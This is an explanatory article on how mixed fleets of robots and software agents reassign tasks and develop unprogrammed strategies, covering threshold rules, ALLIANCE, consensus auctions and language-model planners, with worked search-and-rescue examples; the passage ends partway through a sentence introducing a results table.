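# Unprogrammed strategies and task reassignment in fleets of robots and software agents

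## What counts as a mixed fleet, a reassigned task and an unprogrammed behaviour?

A mixed fleet is a group of robots and software agents that work on one mission. The usual example is search and rescue, but mixed fleets also explore tunnels, watch forest fires and carry out military reconnaissance. The initial division of work seldom lasts the whole mission, because robots break down, batteries run low and doorways turn out to be blocked. Engineers have therefore given fleets ways to reassign tasks among their members without waiting for a person. With two newer techniques, reinforcement learning and large language models, fleets can also develop unprogrammed behaviour, meaning ways of working that nobody wrote down for them. Task reassignment and unprogrammed behaviour can look alike to an observer, but a person in charge of a mission has reason to distinguish them because they differ in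 what can go wrong and in what a person can check beforehand.

### An example fleet

Suppose an earthquake has brought down part of a warehouse district with an unknown number of people inside. Ground robot A walks on four legs, carries supplies and recognises people at close range. Drones B and C cover ground quickly and can look into streets that A cannot enter, but from a safe height they cannot recognise a person half buried in rubble. A mapping program merges the pictures from all three machines into one map and picks the places that need another look. A scheduling program keeps the task list and reassigns tasks. One mission leader sets the goal and has the authority to approve or stop changes.

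The fleet is invented but closely resembles a real one. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that a NASA-led team took to the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency's contest in which robots search unknown underground spaces for objects. The rules allowed a single human supervisor to command the robots, with 30 minutes to set up and 30 to 60 minutes to explore. The team usually aimed to send in four to six ground robots. Its planning program, Copilot, had about 60 tasks to schedule for the setup and deployment of four robots, and recalculated the plan roughly every 1.5 seconds. Many of these tasks ran automatically, but the supervisor had to make a go/no-go decision before a robot was sent into the cave.

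According to *NeBula* (2021), an earlier account of the same team's system, Copilot treats the human supervisor as a member of the fleet and schedules that person's tasks along with the robots'. The supervisor may also overrule the program.

### Agents, tasks and roles

An agent is a robot or program that senses or reads its situation and chooses actions towards a goal. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, defines an agent in much the same way, as something that acts independently, reacts to its environment and pursues a goal. The mapping program counts as an agent only because it picks places to look at again. If it merely stitched pictures together, it would be a tool. The same article uses the word "swarm" only for machines of one type, so the example fleet is a team, not a swarm.

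"Mixed" can mean several things. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways agents may differ: what they observe, how their surroundings affect them, how they affect their surroundings, what they are rewarded for, and how they decide. A and B already differ in the first three when they leave the factory. B and C are identical machines, but training can make them decide differently.

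Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, define a task as a subgoal that the overall goal requires and that robots can achieve independently of other subgoals. Their definition covers both delivering a package to a room and watching an entrance for intruders. Separating the two is more convenient for a mission leader. A task, such as bringing supplies to a building, has a definite end, while a role, such as radio relay, is a continuing responsibility that may involve many tasks. Reassignment means changing, during a mission, which agent holds which task or role. Robot soccer teams do this constantly, re-evaluating who plays which role around ten times a second. A role need not be named in the code; the survey *Multi-Agent Role Allocation* distinguishes explicitly defined roles from implicit ones.

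In a centralised fleet, one planner collects the information and assigns the work. In a decentralised fleet, the agents divide the work by exchanging messages. In the example fleet, the scheduling program is normally the planner, but when the radio link to it fails, A, B and C have to divide the work themselves. Gerkey and Matarić judged central assignment the more likely choice for fleets of up to about 200 robots, so for three machines the reason to decentralise is the risk of losing the link, not speed. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) describes a hybrid used in simulated disasters, in which a language model directs the whole team but can hand a group of robots over to a protocol that they run among themselves.

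### Learning and language models

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, using a numerical reward. In the multi-agent version that Hu and colleagues set out, each agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward at every time step. Training adjusts each agent's policy, the mapping from observations to actions, to maximise the group's expected total reward, E[Σₖ γᵏ Σᵢ rᵢ(t+k)]. Here r is the reward, i runs over the agents, k runs over future time steps, and the discount factor γ, normally below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the designer writes the reward but not the policy, training can produce strategies that nobody specified.

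A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and calls other software, known as tools, to carry them out. In *HEROIC*, Chauhan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a simulated rescue team of one drone and one legged ground robot, each directed by such an agent. Each robot's model receives the state of the mission, the current division of tasks and its partner's messages, then picks from a short list of actions, such as moving, scanning an area, reporting a finding or sending a message. A separate layer with no language model runs once a second and controls the robots' movement.

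### Three kinds of change

The kinds differ in how much is new. It may be only that a different robot or agent takes over a task, or existing skills may be combined in a new way, or the way of acting may itself be new.

**Reassignment under a designed rule.** Drone B's battery runs low with a third of its search strip unflown. The scheduling program gives the rest to drone C because its designers wrote a rule that assigns an unfinished strip to the nearest drone with enough charge. Nobody planned for C to fly that strip that afternoon, but the rule fully covers the case. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) describes a real example, in which robots from the Subterranean Challenge bid for tasks and any of them can explore a side passage that another left unfinished.

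A designed rule can also produce a change that looks like insight. In a simulation by Chauhan and colleagues, a drone can stop searching for people and help a ground robot instead, by inspecting likely rubble from above, following the robot and finding it a way in. The switch depends on a formula. The detector needs a target at least 30 pixels tall, so the greatest range at which it can recognise a person is R = f·h/30, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels (244.3) and h is the height of the visible part of the person in metres. R is 13.8 metres for someone standing in the open, but only 4.2 metres for someone with 30% of the body showing. Because the drone may not fly below 6 metres, it cannot recognise the partly hidden person from the air, so the program changes its role.

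The inputs come from the mission brief, so the drone may be a helper from the start. It can also switch roles mid-mission, when a sweep finds nothing and the program lowers its estimate of how much of the person is visible. In 300 simplified simulations of a search in a collapsed house, 42 searches succeeded only with the switch, and none failed because of it. The drone never switched roles on open ground or in forest.

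**Existing skills can combine in an unplanned way.** A walks into a long covered loading bay. B and C each have one skill for moving to the nearest spot with a weak radio signal and relaying from there, and another for staying 30 metres away from any other drone. C stops at the first weak spot, and B, which has to keep its distance, stops at the next one. As A goes deeper, the fleet forms a radio chain back to the mission leader, which lets A go further in than anyone had intended. Engineers wrote and tested both skills, but none of them wrote an instruction to form a chain.

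**A new strategy found by learning or reasoning.** Suppose engineers train B and C in a simulator with a reward for every person the fleet reaches within the hour. After many thousands of runs, C no longer sweeps its own strip. It flies one junction ahead of A, hovers until A has made the turn, then moves on, so that A never has to wait for the map. Nobody wrote a rule for scouting, and the behaviour is stored in the weights of a neural network rather than in a line of code. A language-model agent might arrive at the same manoeuvre without being trained to, by reasoning about the messages A sends while A is waiting.

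An unprogrammed behaviour is a group behaviour that no designer wrote down as a rule, plan or role. The radio chain and the scouting drone are examples. C's takeover of B's strip follows a written rule, so it is programmed, even if it surprises someone who has not read the rule.

Some systems fit more than one category. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, give their robots a fixed list of behavioural phases. The probability that a robot passes from phase m to phase n in a short interval Δt is about λ·χ·Δt, where χ, between 0 and 1, encodes the triggering conditions for the task, such as a sighted target or a failing radio link, and λ is a rate that the controller learns. The phases and triggers are therefore a designed rule, but the timing is learned. Language-model agents are also hard to classify. An agent with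 a fixed menu of tools can only rearrange listed actions, which looks like a combination of existing skills, but its grounds for choosing an arrangement come from a model that nobody wrote line by line. Such an agent belongs with the new strategies whenever those grounds matter to the decision.

### What "emergent" means

Researchers often call such behaviour emergent, meaning that a group-level pattern arises from local interactions and is not contained in any single agent's program. In practice, the term is used more loosely. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) find no consensus on either "emergence" or "swarm", and offer as a test case a light show in which 400 drones form the picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call this a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists do not, because they look at the process behind it. The radio chain is emergent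 in the sense used here, but the bird is not if a central script gives every drone its position.

An emergent behaviour can still be intended. The robots of Jin and colleagues use local interactions to forage, search and change formation, as their designers planned.

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the most precise version of the idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He called a state of a whole system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules that govern the parts and from outside conditions, but only by simulating the interactions step by step. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, one five-cell pattern keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, and the only known way to find that out is to run it.

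Researchers disagree about whether emergence depends on the observer. Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, holds that weak emergence comes in degrees but depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. Vega and Nowzari think the label ultimately depends on the observer's perception and background knowledge. A mission leader's surprise is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is unprogrammed. It is irrelevant on Bedau's view, and a better briefing would remove it on Vega and Nowzari's, so a test for unprogrammed behaviour has to start from what the designers wrote.

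### Why the evidence and the approval differ

Engineers can inspect a designed rule before the mission and sometimes prove things about it. One common rule repeatedly picks the best remaining match of robot and task until no robots are left. Gerkey and Matarić report that for one-off assignments it always yields at least half the value of the ideal assignment. The proof doesn't cover the numbers fed into the rule, and they warn that leaving a relevant factor out of those numbers can be catastrophic. Even so, a mission leader can approve the rule once, before launch, and afterwards only needs to be told that C now has B's strip. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) sets out a scale of emergence whose simplest type covers deterministic parts whose normal behaviour people can specify, test and approve in advance. The handover of the strip is of that type or close to it.

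Testing each skill separately does not show what happens when skills are combined. B and C can relay the signal perfectly, but nothing is searching from the air while they do, and inspecting the relay skill alone would not reveal that. The whole fleet has to be run under varied conditions, in simulation or in the field, which is the practical side of Bedau's definition. The leader then has to approve the arrangement rather than the individual skills, and might accept the chain for ten minutes but refuse it for an hour. Because every skill is familiar, a short description of the arrangement is probably enough for the leader to decide.

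A learned strategy is harder to assess. Jin and colleagues caution that a learned policy may do well in training with no guarantee that it will work once the layout or the density of robots changes, and that it gives little insight into why a collective behaviour appears. C's scouting may work only because the simulator's corridors were wide. The leader therefore needs evidence from trials in conditions the training left out. Until those trials exist, the leader can refuse the strategy or confine it within operating limits, which are conditions set beforehand within which the fleet may change its plan without asking. For example, C might be allowed to scout as long as B keeps sweeping.

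All this seems to favour designed rules, as Gerkey and Matarić concluded in 2004. They argued that the exact behaviour of emergent systems is difficult if not impossible to predict. Their intuition was also that people will find it easier to cooperate with robots that cooperate deliberately. Vega and Nowzari, by contrast, argue that a system with no weakly emergent properties is probably too inflexible for unknown surroundings.

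The results of Chauhan and colleagues partly support each side. In full simulations of a collapsed warehouse, their team, with its role switch, reached the victims in 82% of missions, against 21% for the next-best method. In a search for a hiker under dense trees, where the drone could see neither the person nor the trail from any height, the team succeeded in 18 of 25 missions, while two robots sweeping back and forth in fixed lines succeeded in 19.

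## How can a fleet reassign its own tasks?

A fleet that reassigns its own tasks needs a way to detect that nobody is doing a task and a way to decide which robot takes it on. Engineers have used rules copied from insect colonies, timers inside each robot, and auctions. A language model can also assign tasks, but the older methods follow written rules, so an engineer can work out by hand what they will do, including when they will fail.

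### Response thresholds

Biologists devised the simplest of these rules to explain how insect colonies divide labour. Each task has an urgency s that workers can sense, for example from the hunger signals of larvae, and each worker has a threshold θ for that task. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* (2026) attributes the fixed-threshold version to Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg, and gives the probability that a worker responds as sⁿ/(sⁿ + θⁿ). A larger n makes workers switch more abruptly from ignoring the task to doing it.

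Suppose either of two robots can clear a blocked doorway, one with a threshold of 2 and the other with a threshold of 8. At an urgency of 4, the first responds with probability 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and the second with probability 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2, so the first usually does the job. If the first breaks down and the urgency climbs to 16, the second robot's probability rises to 256/(256 + 64) = 0.8. Nobody has to tell the second robot about the breakdown, because it reacts to the blocked doorway.

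*Social influence and interaction bias can drive emergent behavioural specialization* (2020) sets out a second rule, which determines how fast the urgency climbs. At each time step the urgency rises by a fixed amount δ and falls by α times the fraction of the group working on the task, so it stays level when that fraction equals δ/α. In a group of three robots with δ = 1 and α = 3, one working robot keeps the urgency at 4. Once that robot stops, the urgency takes 12 steps to reach 16. The backup robot will probably have stepped in long before then, because it has a new chance to respond at every step. Combining the probabilities from each step gives a 63% chance that it has responded by the time the urgency is 6, and about 95% by the time it is 9.

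The method needs no radio, which is useful underground, but it coordinates the robots only loosely. If both robots decide independently at an urgency of 4, there is a 16% chance that both go to the doorway and a 16% chance that neither does. Such errors matter little in a colony of thousands, but a fleet of three that sends two robots to one doorway wastes a third of its workforce.

The response-threshold rule works in robots even though it doesn't fully explain how ants divide their work. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (2021) compared the fixed-threshold model with real colonies that mixed two genotypes, two age groups or two body types, and found that thresholds alone did not account for which ants did which tasks.

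### Impatience and acquiescence in ALLIANCE

*ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) combines a similar build-up of urgency with knowledge of what the other robots are doing. Each robot broadcasts its current activity at regular intervals. The robots don't negotiate, and no central planner directs them. For every task it can do, a robot keeps a number called its motivation, which starts at zero and grows at a rate called impatience. When the motivation crosses a threshold, the robot starts the task.

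At each time step, the robot's motivation to do a task is m(t) = [m(t − 1) + impatience(t)] × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄. Each f is either 1 or 0, so a single zero resets the motivation to zero. This happens when the robot's sensors show that the task no longer needs doing, when the robot is busy with something else, when a teammate announces for the first time that it has taken the task, or when the robot has given up the task.

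Impatience has a fast and a slow rate. Suppose the threshold is 100 and drone C's motivation to deliver supplies grows by 20 a minute if nobody is delivering them, but by only 5 a minute while ground robot A reports that it is doing so. C would wait 5 minutes in the first case and 20 in the second. A's reports slow the growth of C's motivation only for a limited period, and they can reset it to zero only once. Without these limits, Parker points out, a robot that kept failing and retrying could hold up the mission indefinitely.

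Acquiescence lets a failing robot give up its task. If the robot hasn't finished after a set time, it yields to any teammate that has started the same task, and after another set time it gives up even if nobody has. In Parker's example, one robot unloads boxes from a truck into temporary storage and another carries them from there to conveyor belts. Dirt on the first robot's camera stops it from finding boxes. It cannot detect the fault, so it keeps trying and keeps reporting that it is unloading. The second robot sees no boxes arrive, grows impatient and starts to unload the truck, and the first then gives up. An extension of the system sets the waiting times using the average duration of recent attempts plus one standard deviation.

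Parker tried this on three small wheeled robots, GREEN, BLUE and GOLD, which had to find two mock waste spills, move them to a collection point and regularly report progress from the doorway. With all three working, GREEN and BLUE each moved a spill, and GOLD, which had no spill to move, did the reporting. Parker then removed BLUE. GOLD's motivation to move BLUE's spill grew until it took over that task, which left nobody reporting. But every robot could report, and the motivation to do so kept growing while nobody did, so GREEN and GOLD occasionally left the spills to report. Such intermittent cover would work less well for radio relay, since the link may be down when somebody needs it.

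Parker also proved that a team run this way either completes its mission or has suffered a robot failure. After a failure, the only tasks left undone are those that the failed robot was built to do or that depend on its abilities. The proof assumes that at least one robot can do each task, that every robot's impatience keeps growing, and that work on a task always brings it nearer to completion unless the robot doing it has failed. It also assumes that robots never make more work for each other, an assumption that is easy to violate. Parker gives the example of two cleaning robots that drop rubbish on the floor whenever they empty a bin. If they clean the floor first, they have to clean it again, and the only sure way to prevent this is for a designer to program the order of the tasks.

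### From the Contract Net to CBBA

An auction assigns tasks before work starts. In the Contract Net, a widely used early protocol, an agent with a task to assign broadcasts a request for bids. Agents that are free and able to do the task reply, and the first agent awards it to one of them. The winner may then recruit others in the same way. Parker objected that such schemes tend to stop at the award, on the assumption that the winner will finish the job or that some outside monitor will report it if the winner doesn't. Parker suspected that a hybrid of negotiation and impatience would do better than either alone.

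The Contract Net also relies on the agent that runs each auction. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) removed the auctioneer in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), each robot works out the winners itself from bids it exchanges with its neighbours. A "bundle" is the set of tasks one robot plans to do.

Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, describe how robots can reassign tasks by bidding on them. Each robot adds tasks to its own plan, placing each one at the point in its route where it brings the largest gain, and uses that gain as its bid. It then sends its neighbours lists of the highest bids it knows of, the robots that made them, and the times it last had contact with each robot. It merges the lists it receives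 with its own and drops any task for which another robot has bid more. It must also drop every task it added after the lost one, because it calculated those bids for a route that included the lost task. Then it bids again, and the cycle repeats until the lists stop changing.

Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) built CBBA into a planner for unmanned vehicles. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, they state that CBBA always reaches a conflict-free assignment if the network is strongly connected, meaning that every vehicle can get messages to every other, if necessary through a third. A conflict-free assignment never gives the same task to two vehicles, but it may leave some tasks unassigned. Their version planned ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second.

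When each robot takes one task and its bids stay fixed, CBBA gives the same result as a planner that repeatedly awards the highest remaining bid. Gerkey and Matarić report that this greedy rule achieves at least half the ideal value. When robots bundle several tasks, this guarantee holds only if the tasks show diminishing returns, meaning that adding one task to a robot's plan never raises its bid for another.

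### A worked auction, and what happens when A fails

The supply bids below come from an earthquake scenario by Guillet and colleagues, in which a ground robot and two drones compete to deliver medical supplies. The other bids are invented. Each robot may hold one task, and a higher bid means the robot could do the task better.

| Robot | Supplies | Survey | Radio relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ground robot) | 10 | 4 | 2 |
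| B (drone) | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| C (drone) | 8 | 7 | 6 |

In the first round every robot bids on its best task. A bids 10 for supplies, B bids 9 for the survey and C bids 8 for supplies. They exchange lists, and C finds that A has bid more and drops supplies. In the second round, C's 7 for the survey would lose to B's 9, but nobody has bid on the relay, so C takes that with a bid of 6. The next exchange changes nothing and the auction ends, with A on supplies, B on the survey and C on the relay. The total is 25, and no other assignment reaches more than 22.

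Then A breaks down. If the two remaining drones hold a full new auction, B bids 9 for the survey and C bids 8 for supplies. Neither has a rival, so the auction ends after one round, with a total of 17 and no drone on the relay. This is the highest total of the six possible assignments.

The drones could instead auction only the task that A dropped. B and C already hold one task each, so neither can bid, the supplies stay where they are, and the total is 15. A fleet with a spare robot, or one that allowed B to queue a second task behind its survey, would not face this choice. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) describes a planner for mixed teams that can either repair the existing plan or recompute it from scratch after an unexpected event. Repair disturbs fewer roles, while recomputing can find a better total but reopens every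 role, including those that were working.

The full auction scores only 2 points higher, and the scores leave out the relay's value to the rest of the mission. C's bid of 6 measures how well C could do the relaying, but not what the relay is worth to B, whose survey pictures may not reach the mapping program without it, or to the mission leader, who may lose track of the fleet. If leaving the relay empty reduces the value of the rest of the mission by more than 2 points, moving C was a mistake. If B's survey is worthless without a link, the fleet's useful work has fallen from 15 points to 8, even though its recorded score has risen to 17.

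A designer can write such a dependence into the auction, but only if someone has thought of it. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues, 2011) extended CBBA to tasks whose value depends on whether a robot has taken another task, or on when they are done relative to other tasks. Robots can bid pessimistically, waiting until another robot has taken the supporting task, or optimistically, expecting that one will. If the designer declares the survey worth 9 with a relay and nothing without one, the best plan for the two drones is to stay where they are, for 15 points. Sending C to deliver supplies while B relays gives 13.

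With thresholds or impatience, the pressure to fill the empty relay grows the longer it stands empty, provided the robots can sense a weak signal or have the relay on their task lists. An auction with fixed bids will leave the relay empty each time it runs, unless the designer makes the bids rise the longer a task goes undone.

### Broken links, stale bids and repeated swapping

CBBA's guarantee fails when the network splits, which is likely in a collapsed building. Each group then reaches its own agreement. If B and C lose contact after A's breakdown, B keeps the survey and C takes the supplies, and their choices happen not to conflict. If B's bid for supplies had been 10, both drones would have flown to the same building.

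A fleet can also mistake lost communication for a breakdown. In ALLIANCE, a robot counts a teammate as lost after a set period without messages, and any fleet that reacts to breakdowns needs a similar rule. If a concrete wall is blocking A's messages, C leaves the relay to deliver supplies that are already on their way. Without the relay, B's messages may also stop reaching C, which then counts B as lost too. A longer waiting period makes this less likely but delays the response to a real breakdown. Parker reports that ALLIANCE teams still finish their missions when communication fails, though they may need more time and energy.

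Even on a working network, a bid reflects conditions at the time the robot calculated it. Suppose C bid 8 for supplies before spending 40 minutes hovering as a relay, and its battery now justifies a bid of only 5. Moving C would then bring 14 points, against 15 for leaving it alone, so using the old bid leads to the wrong decision. CBBA's record of last contacts helps a robot judge which of two messages has newer information, but even the newer one may be out of date. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2013) extends CBBA to robots whose messages are not synchronised and addresses problems that appear when a decentralised planner runs in real time.

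Frequent updates keep bids current but can make robots swap tasks repeatedly. The planner that Cummings and colleagues built ran once a second. If B and C bid 7.0 and 7.1 for the same inspection, a gust of wind can reverse the order, and the next gust can reverse it back. Both drones drain their batteries flying back and forth, even though each swap looks like an improvement. The rule about dropping later tasks can spread the disruption, since a robot that loses the first task in its bundle puts all the others back up for auction. The usual remedy is to penalize changes. A penalty of 3 points per move would have kept C on the relay after A's breakdown, because moving it gained only 2. The same penalty would also block a worthwhile move that gained 2 points, so it has to reflect the time and battery power a change uses.

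The hardest errors to catch come from bids that are up to date and agreed on but leave out relevant facts. In the scenario by Guillet and colleagues, robot A wins the supplies task because it is closest. The human operator knows that aftershocks have weakened the building, which A's weight might bring down, and has also spotted a fallen power line on A's route that the robots' sensors missed. The auction scores only distance and specialisation, so it cannot account for either fact, and Guillet and colleagues therefore let an operator's bid override a robot's. Adding more factors to the formula helps up to a point, but each one needs data and computing time, which can delay the decision in a large fleet. The planner of Cummings and colleagues similarly did not model uncertainty about the vehicles' own health, so a drone with a failing motor would bid the same as a sound one.

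### Rules about order

Some missions require one task to come before another, such as clearing a doorway before sending supplies through it. *Event-Driven Sleep-Wake Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robots under LTL Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules separately from the choice of which robot does each task. It expresses the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The system accepts rules that bar a robot from a place and rules that require one task to be complete before another.

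Whenever a robot finishes a step, the program removes every action that is physically impossible or permanently forbidden. A robot with no actions left is out for the rest of the mission. The program then removes actions that have to wait for an earlier task. A robot with no actions left at this point goes to "sleep", and the program checks it again when a finished task might unblock it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses the next action among the robots still awake. Li and colleagues trained the policy without any rules about task order and did not retrain it when they added those rules.

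They tested the system in simulated logistics missions with up to 36 robots and 100 tasks. The largest missions took an average of 20.0 time units without rules, 21.2 with ten rules and 26.3 with sixty, and the fleet never broke a rule. A simple scheduler that always picked the nearest permitted job ran behind the same filters, so it never broke a rule either, but it took 25.8 units with ten rules and 30.0 with sixty. The filters therefore kept the fleet within the rules, while the learned policy made it faster. A genetic algorithm that planned the whole mission in advance succeeded in only about 2% of the largest missions with ten rules, partly because the simulator skipped any task that was still blocked when the plan reached it.

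The simulator was easier than a disaster site because every movement, loading and unloading worked as intended. Order rules would not have preserved the relay in the worked example either, because "X before Y" requires X to end, and a radio relay has to continue for as long as others need it. The other kind of rule could forbid C from visiting the supply point, but that ban would still apply after another robot had taken over the relay.

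### Moving robots between teams

Larger operations may have several teams, each with its own area, and must decide whether one team should give a robot to another. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from Hamilton's rule, a principle in biology about when an animal gains by helping its relatives. A robot may move from team i to team j if wⱼB > wᵢC, where B is the receiving team's gain, C is the giving team's loss, and the weights w express how important each team's mission is. If the receiving team's mission matters twice as much, a gain of 2 justifies a loss of 3, because 2 × 2 is more than 3.

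If the robots are identical and each extra robot helps a team less than the one before, repeated moves under this test and a bidding rule end at the best possible allocation. This is not guaranteed for mixed teams, because how much a robot helps depends on which other robots are in the team. Karam and colleagues prove that finding the best allocation is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the fleet grows. When they generated training examples, they allowed an hour to create each one and find its exact answer, and 600 attempts with seven teams ran out of time.

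They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the exact answers to 14,400 smaller cases, using information that each team can get from its neighbours. On 1,800 cases not used in training, the network chose the right team for 90% of robots. Leaving every robot in place would have been right for 82%, so the network's accuracy on robots that should have moved is more informative. It chose the correct destination for 67% of those.

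The test also assesses one robot at a time. Two robots may each pass on the assumption that the other will stay, and then both leave. To prevent the worst outcome, Karam and colleagues add a fixed rule to their firefighting example that each team must keep at least one sensing robot, because in their model water carriers achieve nothing without one. A similar rule requiring at least one relay would have kept C in place after A's breakdown, whatever the bids. Even when such a rule is met, the learned method does not ensure that several moves made together will improve the mission.

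In five paired trials with 15 physical robots and a modelled fire, teams that exchanged robots brought the fire below the stopping threshold every time, while teams with fixed membership did so twice. Five pairs is a small sample, and fixed teams are a weak baseline. The trials support moving robots between teams but do not show whether a simpler rule for choosing the moves would have done as well as the network.

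## Have real mixed fleets reassigned roles on their own?

A few have, in small trials where the organisers staged the failure. In the best-documented case, one of three laboratory robots stopped its own task to pick up an object that another had dropped. Armies and companies have flown more machines over larger areas, but they have published much less about which jobs moved from one machine to another and why.

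A trial counts as an example only if it uses physical machines of different types and a task or role moves from one machine to another during the mission without a person choosing which machine takes it. Many reported successes miss one of these conditions. Some happened in simulation or with identical drones, and in others the fleet divided the work at the start and never changed the assignments.

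### Recovering a dropped object

*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) describes CoMuRoS, the Collaborative Multi-Robot System. A person types a goal into a chat window, and a language-model agent called the Task Manager breaks it into subtasks and assigns each one to a robot, using a file that lists what every robot can do. Each robot then uses its own language model to write a short program for its subtask, built from functions that engineers supplied, such as finding an object or driving up to it.

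The robots watch for unexpected events while they work. A language model classifies each event as relevant or irrelevant to the team's tasks, and the robots report only the relevant ones. A dog barking during indoor cleaning, for example, is not reported. Each report triggers a new round of planning, in which the Task Manager reads the chat history, the event, the state of each robot and the status of each task (completed, in progress or interrupted). It then sends out new subtasks that cover all the unfinished work.

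In the main hardware test, a four-legged robot was carrying a green object to a delivery point while a wheeled robot with an arm drove towards a bottle. An experimenter knocked the green object to the floor. A third, smaller robot detected the fall and reported it. The Task Manager assigned the wheeled robot to pick the object up and the four-legged robot to sit down, because the arm could not reach the four-legged robot's back while it was standing. After the handover, the four-legged robot finished its delivery and the wheeled robot went back to the bottle.

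This worked in 9 of 10 trials with GPT-4o as the language model. The one failure came from a wrong sequence of steps in the new plan. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. In a separate test, someone threw a red object in front of the small robot, which detected it, classified it as irrelevant and let the others carry on.

Nobody had written a rule that the wheeled robot should rescue the green object. Engineers had written the individual skills, the file of abilities and the general instructions for replanning, and the model used these to combine existing skills in a new way. Borate and colleagues call the cooperation emergent, but it did not arise from local interactions, because a single central program wrote the whole plan. The new plan took effect without anyone's approval, although the chat window displays the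 event next to the revised plan and the user can interrupt at any time.

In a second set of trials, three small wheeled robots carried a box together to a table, and a robot arm pushed a ball off the table into the box. This succeeded in all 8 trials, but the robots followed their first plan and so reassigned no tasks. The researchers then moved the table slightly so that the ball would miss. The arm's camera detected the miss, and since none of the robots could pick up the ball, the Task Manager prompted the user to put it in the box. All 5 of these trials succeeded. They count as reassignments, but the task went to a person nearby, and a ground robot deep inside a collapsed warehouse may have no such helper.

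The planner did even better in written tests. Given a written command and a written description of an event, it produced a correct new plan every time when it used another model, Grok 3, across five scenarios with three tasks each and five repeats. Borate and colleagues scored only the cases in which the first plan was correct and the event was relevant. These tests therefore don't measure whether the planner can notice that something has gone wrong, which a real fleet has to do first.

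CoMuRoS also replans when no robot changes role. In a simulated disaster, a drone searched for survivors while a four-legged robot delivered first-aid kits. When the drone found someone, the Task Manager sent the coordinates to the four-legged robot as its new destination, and the drone continued its search.

This scheme is not well suited to a continuing role such as radio relay. The Task Manager reconsiders every incomplete task, and a relay task is never complete, so the Task Manager reconsiders who should do it after each relevant event. A language model might account for the relay's value to the other robots, which the bids in the earlier auction left out, but writing the requirement into the scenario file is safer.

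### Requests for help and elected leaders

*LLM-HBT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has robots respond to a failed check, a simpler trigger than a judgement about relevance. Each robot is controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that it runs through repeatedly. When a condition fails, the robot first looks for a remedy among its own actions. If it has none, it sends a request for help to a central program, which uses a language model to choose a robot and an action. The chosen robot adds the job to its own tree at high priority, while the robot that requested help waits and keeps checking whether the condition holds.

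Engineers can inspect this trigger before the mission because they wrote every condition and the effects of every action. The four-legged robot, for example, had seven actions and eight conditions. But the robots react only to problems that some condition describes. The request to Alex contains the failed condition, the requirements and effects attached to it, and what the requesting robot can observe. It contains no measure of what the helper would have to put aside, so a minor request could pull a drone away from relay duty.

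LLM-HBT completed all 60 of its simulated tasks, including 20 for a team of a four-legged robot, a drone and an arm. Two planners that search through possible sequences of actions each completed 8 of those 20. On the eight tasks that all three methods finished, LLM-HBT took 45 steps and the search planners took 41 each, so the results for this team do not support Wang and colleagues' claim that their method needs fewer steps.

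The physical test was in a café-like room, with an arm fixed to the bar and a second robot on wheeled legs. The arm could not reach a bottle in a person's hand, so the second robot fetched it. All ten trials succeeded. But the bottle was out of reach from the start, so the trials were closer to an initial division of labour than to a recovery from failure.

In both systems, robots that lose contact with the central program can no longer pass work to one another. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making every robot a language-model agent that takes part in the planning. Each robot first describes its abilities to the others, then proposes a division of the work and writes a campaign speech on why it should lead. The robots vote, and a tie leads to another round. If there is no winner after a set number of rounds, a separate language model picks one.

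The winner's proposal becomes the shared plan, but each robot chooses its own next action from a fixed list of actions, such as moving, picking something up or sending a message. At regular intervals, all the robots review their progress and the leader revises the plan. A new robot can join midway by broadcasting a description of itself.

The vote does a similar job to the bidding in CBBA, but candidates only have to persuade other language models with a campaign speech, rather than submit a number that an engineer can recalculate. The robots elect a leader once for the whole task, and the procedure includes no new vote if that leader breaks down.

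Yu and colleagues also tried the system on real robots, but compared it with other methods only in a simulator. The real teams combined up to four types of machine (a fixed arm, a mobile robot with an arm, a mobile robot without one, and a drone) to pack objects, sort coloured solids and make sandwiches. During some tasks, the researchers disconnected a robot without warning, added a new one or closed an area to one of the robots.

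They compared DynaHMRC with a search planner and with CoELA, a decentralised method in which language-model agents exchange messages but elect no leader. The published success rates, averaged over all tasks and team make-ups, are as follows.

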